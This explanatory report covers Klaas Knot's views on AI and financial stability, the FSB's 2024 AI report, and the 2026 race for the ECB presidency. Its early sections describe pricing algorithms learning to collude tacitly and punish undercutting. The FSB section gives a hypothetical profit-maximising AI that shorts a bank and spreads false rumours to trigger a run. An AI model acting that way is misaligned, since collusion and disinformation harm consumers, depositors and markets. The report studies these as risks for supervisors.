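But Knot mentioned two possible exceptions. Autonomous trading agents might interact in ways that create new market dynamics, and some studies had found that pricing algorithms learn to collude without communicating. He did not name the studies, but the FSB's report four months later described the result in almost the same words and cited *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

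They simulated a market in which two firms sell competing products and a self-learning program sets each firm's price. Both programs chose among 15 prices in every round and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. There were thus 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and each program kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation. After each round it updated one entry:

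new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight that the program gives to future profits. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and normally ended a session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

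They measured collusion by how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the level of a monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings tested. In the main experiment it was 85%, so if a firm would earn €100 under competition and €150 under monopoly, it would earn about €142 with the programs.

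Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high simply because the programs had failed to learn. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own, and in most cases both returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost money by doing so, so the programs had learned a punishment that made undercutting unprofitable. When the researchers reduced the weight on future profits to 0.35, which makes later punishment matter much less, the profit gain fell to 16%. With three firms in the market it was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

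There are good reasons to doubt that real markets work like this. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and they used a simple method called Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, finds little evidence that firms commonly use this method to set prices, and cites work in which collusion broke down once programs moved from their training environment to the market. Evidence from actual prices is more worrying. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

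Something similar can happen in simulated financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaced the well-informed speculators in a model market with self-learning programs. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating with each other, and made the market less efficient.

Collusion is an old problem, but this form is hard to handle with existing tools. Competition law usually targets agreements between firms, and here there are none. Financial supervisors mostly check a model inside the firm that uses it. Each program would seem to be doing its job there, because the harm comes only from how the programs respond to one another. Knot's claim therefore holds better for the four risks on his list than for his exceptions.

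### The FSB report of November 2024

The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) updated the 2017 work and also named four main vulnerabilities. It combined Knot's first two risks into one, dependence on a small number of suppliers. It kept herding, which it called market correlations, and expanded model risk to include poor data and weak governance. The fourth, cyber risk, was not on Knot's July list. The FSB thought AI could make attacks more frequent and more damaging, and that criminals might benefit first because banks were adopting the technology more cautiously.

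In his speech, Knot had worried about the small number of models, but the FSB found in its report that model training was the most competitive part of the supply chain. Several firms were training competitive models, and two thirds of the general-purpose models released in 2023 were open for others to download. The FSB saw the greatest concentration in the specialised chips on which the models run, so a bank could switch models and still depend on the same chipmaker.

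The FSB also described how AI could speed up a crisis. Companies increasingly use software that moves their deposits in response to news and interest rates, so a bank could lose funding faster. If many firms switched off their automated trading systems at once, they could deepen a fall in prices. The report also considers fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not work as intended or within the law. In one example, an AI system told to maximise profit bets against a bank's shares and then spreads false rumours to start a run on the bank. The report puts algorithmic collusion under the same heading, which suggests that the FSB saw it as more than a case of concentration or herding.

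Like Knot, the FSB concluded that existing rules covered many of the dangers, but it added that the rules might need more work. It also lacked the data to judge how urgent that work was. In a 2022 British survey, 72% of responding financial firms used machine learning, but more than half of the firms approached did not reply. In a 2024 survey of all American businesses, fewer than 5% used AI to produce goods or services.

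The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote in its press release, *FSB assesses the financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2024), that the report "calls on" authorities to collect better data, review their rules and improve their own skills. The report itself uses weaker wording, listing steps that authorities "may wish to" take. Knot had said in July that the work was "purely analytical", and the FSB proposed no new rules.

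### What he has said since

Knot said little about AI in his last months in office. In May 2025 he discussed cyber-attacks, mainly as a threat from countries such as Russia and China. He said banks could not do much to prevent them but could make sure their systems were "up and running again quickly", according to Dutch News' *Central bank president Knot urges Europe to end dependency on US* (2025). In his last speech as FSB chair, at a conference in Madrid that June, he said the full impact of AI was only beginning to show. He warned about how fast firms adopt new technology and about their reliance on a few providers.

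By July 2026 cyber risk had become his main concern about AI. The Systemic Risk Centre interviewers asked him about weaknesses in banks' computer systems, a danger regulators had discussed at the IMF's spring meetings. Knot replied that the most capable AI models can find such weaknesses, and that many banks still run old systems that are probably open to attack. He said supervisors "must be extremely alert" and invest in their own knowledge of AI. His successor at the FSB, Andrew Bailey, and DNB under Olaf Sleijpen have also warned about AI.

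Knot also insisted that although a bank may use AI as a tool, "AI cannot take over responsibility for decisions". He would make senior managers prove that they control how their bank uses AI. This requirement would give them a strong reason to test a system before they rely on it. It would help less against an attacker's AI, because a bank's safety then depends on how quickly it can find and repair its own flaws. It also doesn't settle who should be held responsible when banks' programs collude but each bank's managers can show that their own program works as intended.

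## Who succeeded him, and what has he done since 2025?

Knot left the Dutch central bank (DNB) and the FSB on 1 July 2025. Olaf Sleijpen, a member of DNB's board, succeeded him as its president. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, succeeded him as chair of the FSB.

### The two successors

Sleijpen, born in 1970, has a master's degree from Maastricht and, like Knot, a doctorate from Groningen, according to DNB's *Curriculum vitae* (2025). In his thesis, he used American evidence to examine whether a European monetary union also needs a fiscal union, in which members share part of their budgets. His supervisor was Lex Hoogduin, Knot's rival for the DNB presidency in 2011.

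He worked at DNB from 1993 to 2001, advised the ECB's president and Executive Board until 2004, and then spent six years in the pension industry. In 2011 he returned to DNB to head pension fund supervision. He joined the board in February 2020 as director of monetary affairs, so he began his presidency with the recent monetary experience that economists had found lacking in Knot.

Officials who knew Sleijpen expected him to keep to Knot's moderately hawkish line, according to Thomas in *New Dutch CB Chief Seen As Moderate Hawk*. He had stood in for Knot at ECB Governing Council meetings for years. The officials found the choice predictable once the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, had ruled out more controversial candidates, including Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the former minister who nationalised SNS Reaal. DNB expects to make losses for more than half of Sleijpen's seven-year term.

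The FSB's plenary, made up of its member authorities, appoints the chair. Bailey has been governor of the Bank of England since March 2020. Before that he ran the bank's supervisory arm and then the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. He was governor during the British pension fund crisis of 2022, so he already had first-hand experience of the dangers of non-bank finance.

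He took over Knot's unfinished work on non-banks. Knot told the Systemic Risk Centre in July 2026 that the FSB was reviewing why its members had not fully carried out many of its recommendations.

### Warnings about AI

Authorities were short of data after the FSB's 2024 report on AI. The FSB's next report, in October 2025, covered how they could monitor the use of AI in finance and financial firms' dependence on a few suppliers. Many authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked comparable figures.

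Bailey's tone was more urgent by the end of August 2026. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that he told the G20 that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. There is a good case for treating them as an international problem. If a model finds a flaw in software that banks use everywhere, an attacker can exploit it in any country, but a national supervisor can order repairs only at the banks it oversees. The FSB is a natural place to coordinate repairs, although it cannot force anyone to make them.

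DNB published its own warning on 24 November, *Samenloop risico's maakt financieel stelsel kwetsbaarder* ("confluence of risks makes the financial system more vulnerable", 2026). According to *DNB warns AI, cyberattacks and debt could rock financial system* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the warning covered cyberattacks that use AI, a possible bubble in AI investment, and the small number of security companies that protect financial institutions.

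The dependence on security companies is a form of concentration risk that neither Knot nor the FSB stressed in 2024. In July of that year, one such company, CrowdStrike, released a faulty update that accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate.

On the possible bubble, DNB put Dutch exposure to investment in AI infrastructure at about €13.5 billion, which is small relative to the country's pension savings. But DNB warned that borrowed money and complicated financial structures could spread losses quickly and in ways that are hard to predict. The figure also doesn't measure what Dutch investors could lose in a general fall in share prices, since pension funds own shares in many companies whose value depends partly on hopes for AI.

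Sleijpen was most concerned that several shocks could happen at the same time. He named cyberattacks, a stock market correction and higher interest rates, and said that governments had less room in their budgets to absorb setbacks. Interest rates around the world had reached their highest level since 2000, according to DNB. Governments borrowed heavily during the pandemic to support firms and households, and a government that already pays high interest on a large debt would find it harder to do this again after a cyberattack or a market crash.

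DNB advised banks, insurers and pension funds to keep investing in security and back-up systems, and to hold regular crisis drills with other sectors such as energy and telecoms. Joint drills matter because a bank with intact computers still cannot serve customers without electricity or a network. DNB also called for better crisis planning across Europe.

### Consultant, railway envoy and co-author

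Knot now runs a consultancy, KK Economic Advisory. It advises European and Dutch public authorities on crisis management, central bank independence and the financing of public infrastructure, according to his biography at the Systemic Risk Centre. He is also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington, and has joined the Systemic Risk Council of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. He has kept his honorary chairs in Groningen and Amsterdam.

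His most visible Dutch job has been as envoy for the Lelylijn, a proposed railway between Lelystad and Groningen, the capital of his home province. *Klaas Knot past als ECB-baas in het Europese plaatje* (Eppink, 2026) reported that several routes were under study in February 2026. In May, Knot presented plans for the line at a press conference.

In finance, his main project was a report on non-banks for the Group of Thirty, a body of senior figures from central banks, finance and universities that he joined in 2019. He and Agustín Carstens chaired the work. Andrea Enria, formerly the ECB's top banking supervisor, interviewed Knot about the report and said it proposed "sweeping regulatory reforms" that had met "strenuous resistance, especially in some jurisdictions".

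Knot told Enria that the best solution was to make non-banks about as resilient as banks by raising their requirements. He also acknowledged benefits that opponents of tighter rules can cite, including wider access to finance, more competition and better prices.

If governments refused, Knot wanted supervisors to watch the links between banks and non-banks more closely. Banks must hold more capital against risky loans than non-banks do, so the riskiest parts of loans tend to move to non-banks. But only banks can borrow from the central bank in an emergency, so non-banks arrange credit lines with banks. Supervisors can limit this lending or make banks hold more capital against it. He also wanted insurance supervisors to be equally alert, because private equity firms have bought insurers and placed their own private loans on the insurers' books.

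He admitted a serious gap in this second approach. It might protect the banks, but it would not prevent turmoil in government bond markets, and central banks might again feel obliged to step in. Without stronger rules for non-banks, the public would still carry part of the risk.

Knot was more open to changing the rules for banks. He thought supervisors were better at finding new risks than at dropping old ones, and he would accept a review that reduced their staff in some areas. But he opposed lower capital requirements. He argued that American banks had done better than European ones despite higher requirements, and that Europe's real handicap was a banking market still divided along national lines. He wanted a common deposit insurance scheme, so that a euro in a Greek bank would be as safe as one in a German bank.

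### The contest for the ECB presidency

Christine Lagarde's term as ECB president was due to end in October 2027. In February 2026 there was talk that she might leave early, which would let President Emmanuel Macron help choose her successor before the French election of April 2027. Frederik Ducrozet of Pictet Wealth Management told RTÉ that an early vacancy could help Knot, whom he called "a pragmatic hawk". Another economist pointed out that Spain, unlike the Netherlands, had never supplied an ECB president.

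On 5 August, the Dutch finance ministry confirmed that it supported Knot's possible candidacy for ECB president, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nederland steunt kandidatuur Klaas Knot voor ECB-top* (2026). Central Banking's *ECB succession race* described this as a formal nomination, but Lagarde had not yet resigned, so there was no vacancy. The government formally nominated him on 4 November, when Heinen informed the Tweede Kamer, according to Nieuws.nl's *Klaas Knot kandidaat voor presidentschap ECB* (2026).

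In early September Knot had two main rivals. Pablo Hernández de Cos, governor of the Bank of Spain until 2024, had become general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, only in July 2025. Some of the BIS's European shareholders feared the United States would use his early departure to install an American, according to OMFIF's *Outside candidate may emerge as Lagarde successor* (2026). The other rival, Joachim Nagel, ran Germany's central bank, but a German already headed the European Commission. OMFIF named no such obstacle for Knot.

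His prospects improved further in the middle of the month, when Reuters reported that France would support him for the top job at the ECB if it got the post of chief economist, according to *Frankreich unterstützt Knot für EZB-Spitze* (2026). The chief economist has great influence because he or she proposes interest rate decisions to the Governing Council.

On 30 October Lagarde announced that she would resign on 7 February 2027. She said she wanted to speak more freely about matters other than monetary policy. Spain nominated Hernández de Cos on 6 November, the last day for nominations, and Nagel did not stand. That left Knot and Hernández de Cos as the only candidates to succeed her, according to Nieuws.nl's *Klaas Knot strijdt met één kandidaat om ECB-presidentschap* (2026).

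Knot then gave interviews to the Financial Times and the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera. According to The Irish Times, he promised that he would "not hesitate" to act in a debt crisis and was ready to use additional tools if necessary. This was consistent with his record in earlier crises. But he had also said in July that budgets in some EU countries were not on a sustainable path, and called the position of countries such as France and Italy "very delicate". Citing a Bruegel report, he said that 13 countries needed to improve their budget balances before interest payments by more than 3% of national income, and six of them by more than 5%.

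By 17 November the contest was nearly over. Germany had decided to nominate Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, as chief economist. The Irish Times' *Germany nominates Markus Brunnermeier to succeed Philip Lane as chief economist* (2026) described the nomination as part of a deal with France that would make Hernández de Cos president.

On the morning of 26 November, when the leaders met in Brussels, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten was still promising to press Knot's case, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten zet zich op EU-top in voor Knot voor presidentschap ECB* (2026). That afternoon, diplomats told Reuters and AFP that Knot had withdrawn, as B.T.'s *Spansk bankchef i front til at blive ny ECB-formand* (2026) reported. The Dutch government had switched its support to Spain's Hernández de Cos once it was clear that Knot would lose a vote, and the leaders of the 21 euro countries chose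 Hernández de Cos.

Jetten had little choice. A candidate needs the votes of countries with at least 65% of the euro area's population. Germany, France and Spain together have more than half of its 359 million people, so nobody could win if all three were opposed.

### Why Knot lost

Knot's reputation as a hawk is the simplest explanation for the choice of Hernández de Cos, but it had not ruled Knot out. France, which had much to fear from higher rates, had reportedly been willing to accept him in September, when his reputation was the same. Still, that reputation may have made Hernández de Cos more attractive to Macron. Marco Wagner, an analyst at Commerzbank, argued that many governments would prefer a dovish president because their debts were rising, according to McHugh and McNeil (2026), in *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head*. With inflation at 4%, twice the ECB's target,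 the next president might well have to keep rates high.

Darroch (2026) recounts in *Klaas Knot's campaign undone by Macron's backroom lobbying* that the Dutch newspaper NRC put more weight on the bargaining over other posts. By convention, northern and southern countries share the seats on the ECB's Executive Board. At the start of October the German finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, indicated that Germany wanted the seat responsible for financial markets. Darroch writes that Klingbeil planned to nominate Isabel Schnabel for it, but she already held that seat and was about to leave, so the plan was probably to nominate a German successor. France could then have had the chief economist's post, leaving the presidency to a northerner.

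| Post | Expected in early autumn | Leaders' choice |
|---|---|---|
| President | Knot (Netherlands) | Hernández de Cos (Spain) |
| Chief economist | a French candidate | Brunnermeier (Germany) |
| Schnabel's seat | a German candidate | Laurence Boone (France) |

France and Germany in effect swapped seats. With a German as chief economist, the south had the stronger claim to the presidency. Heinen had said on 9 November that he did not want a north-south contest, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heinen wil geen Noord-Zuidstrijd om ECB-voorzitter* (2026), but the convention made one hard to avoid.

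According to NRC, Macron secured the exchange by persuading the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to ask for the chief economist's post. Macron had also met Hernández de Cos at the Élysée in early November. A diplomat in Brussels told NRC that Macron was thinking about his legacy, that the French had been at work long before Lagarde's announcement, and that the Germans were "divided among themselves and indecisive". El Español's *Hernández de Cos vence al halcón holandés Knot y presidirá el BCE* (2026) links to an account that also blames a sudden turn by Macron and chaos in Berlin.

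One anonymous diplomat's account is weak evidence of Macron's motives, and it is unclear whether France changed its mind after September or had never firmly backed Knot. Germany's switch is better established, because Klingbeil's remarks and Brunnermeier's nomination were six weeks apart and pointed to different posts. It is also the most convincing explanation for the result. Macron would have needed much wider support to secure the presidency for Hernández de Cos over German opposition, and Knot's reputation and French preferences mattered mainly because Germany was open to another deal.

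Knot congratulated the winner and said he trusted that Hernández de Cos's calm and wisdom would guide the ECB through turbulent times. The formal appointment is due after the EU summit in December, once the ECB and the European Parliament have given their opinions, according to Nieuws.nl's *Knot feliciteert De Cos als volgende president van de ECB* (2026).

According to Darroch, the Financial Times reported in late November that euro countries were trying to find Knot another senior post. The leaders' choice will create a vacancy at the BIS, where Knot sat on the board while he ran DNB.
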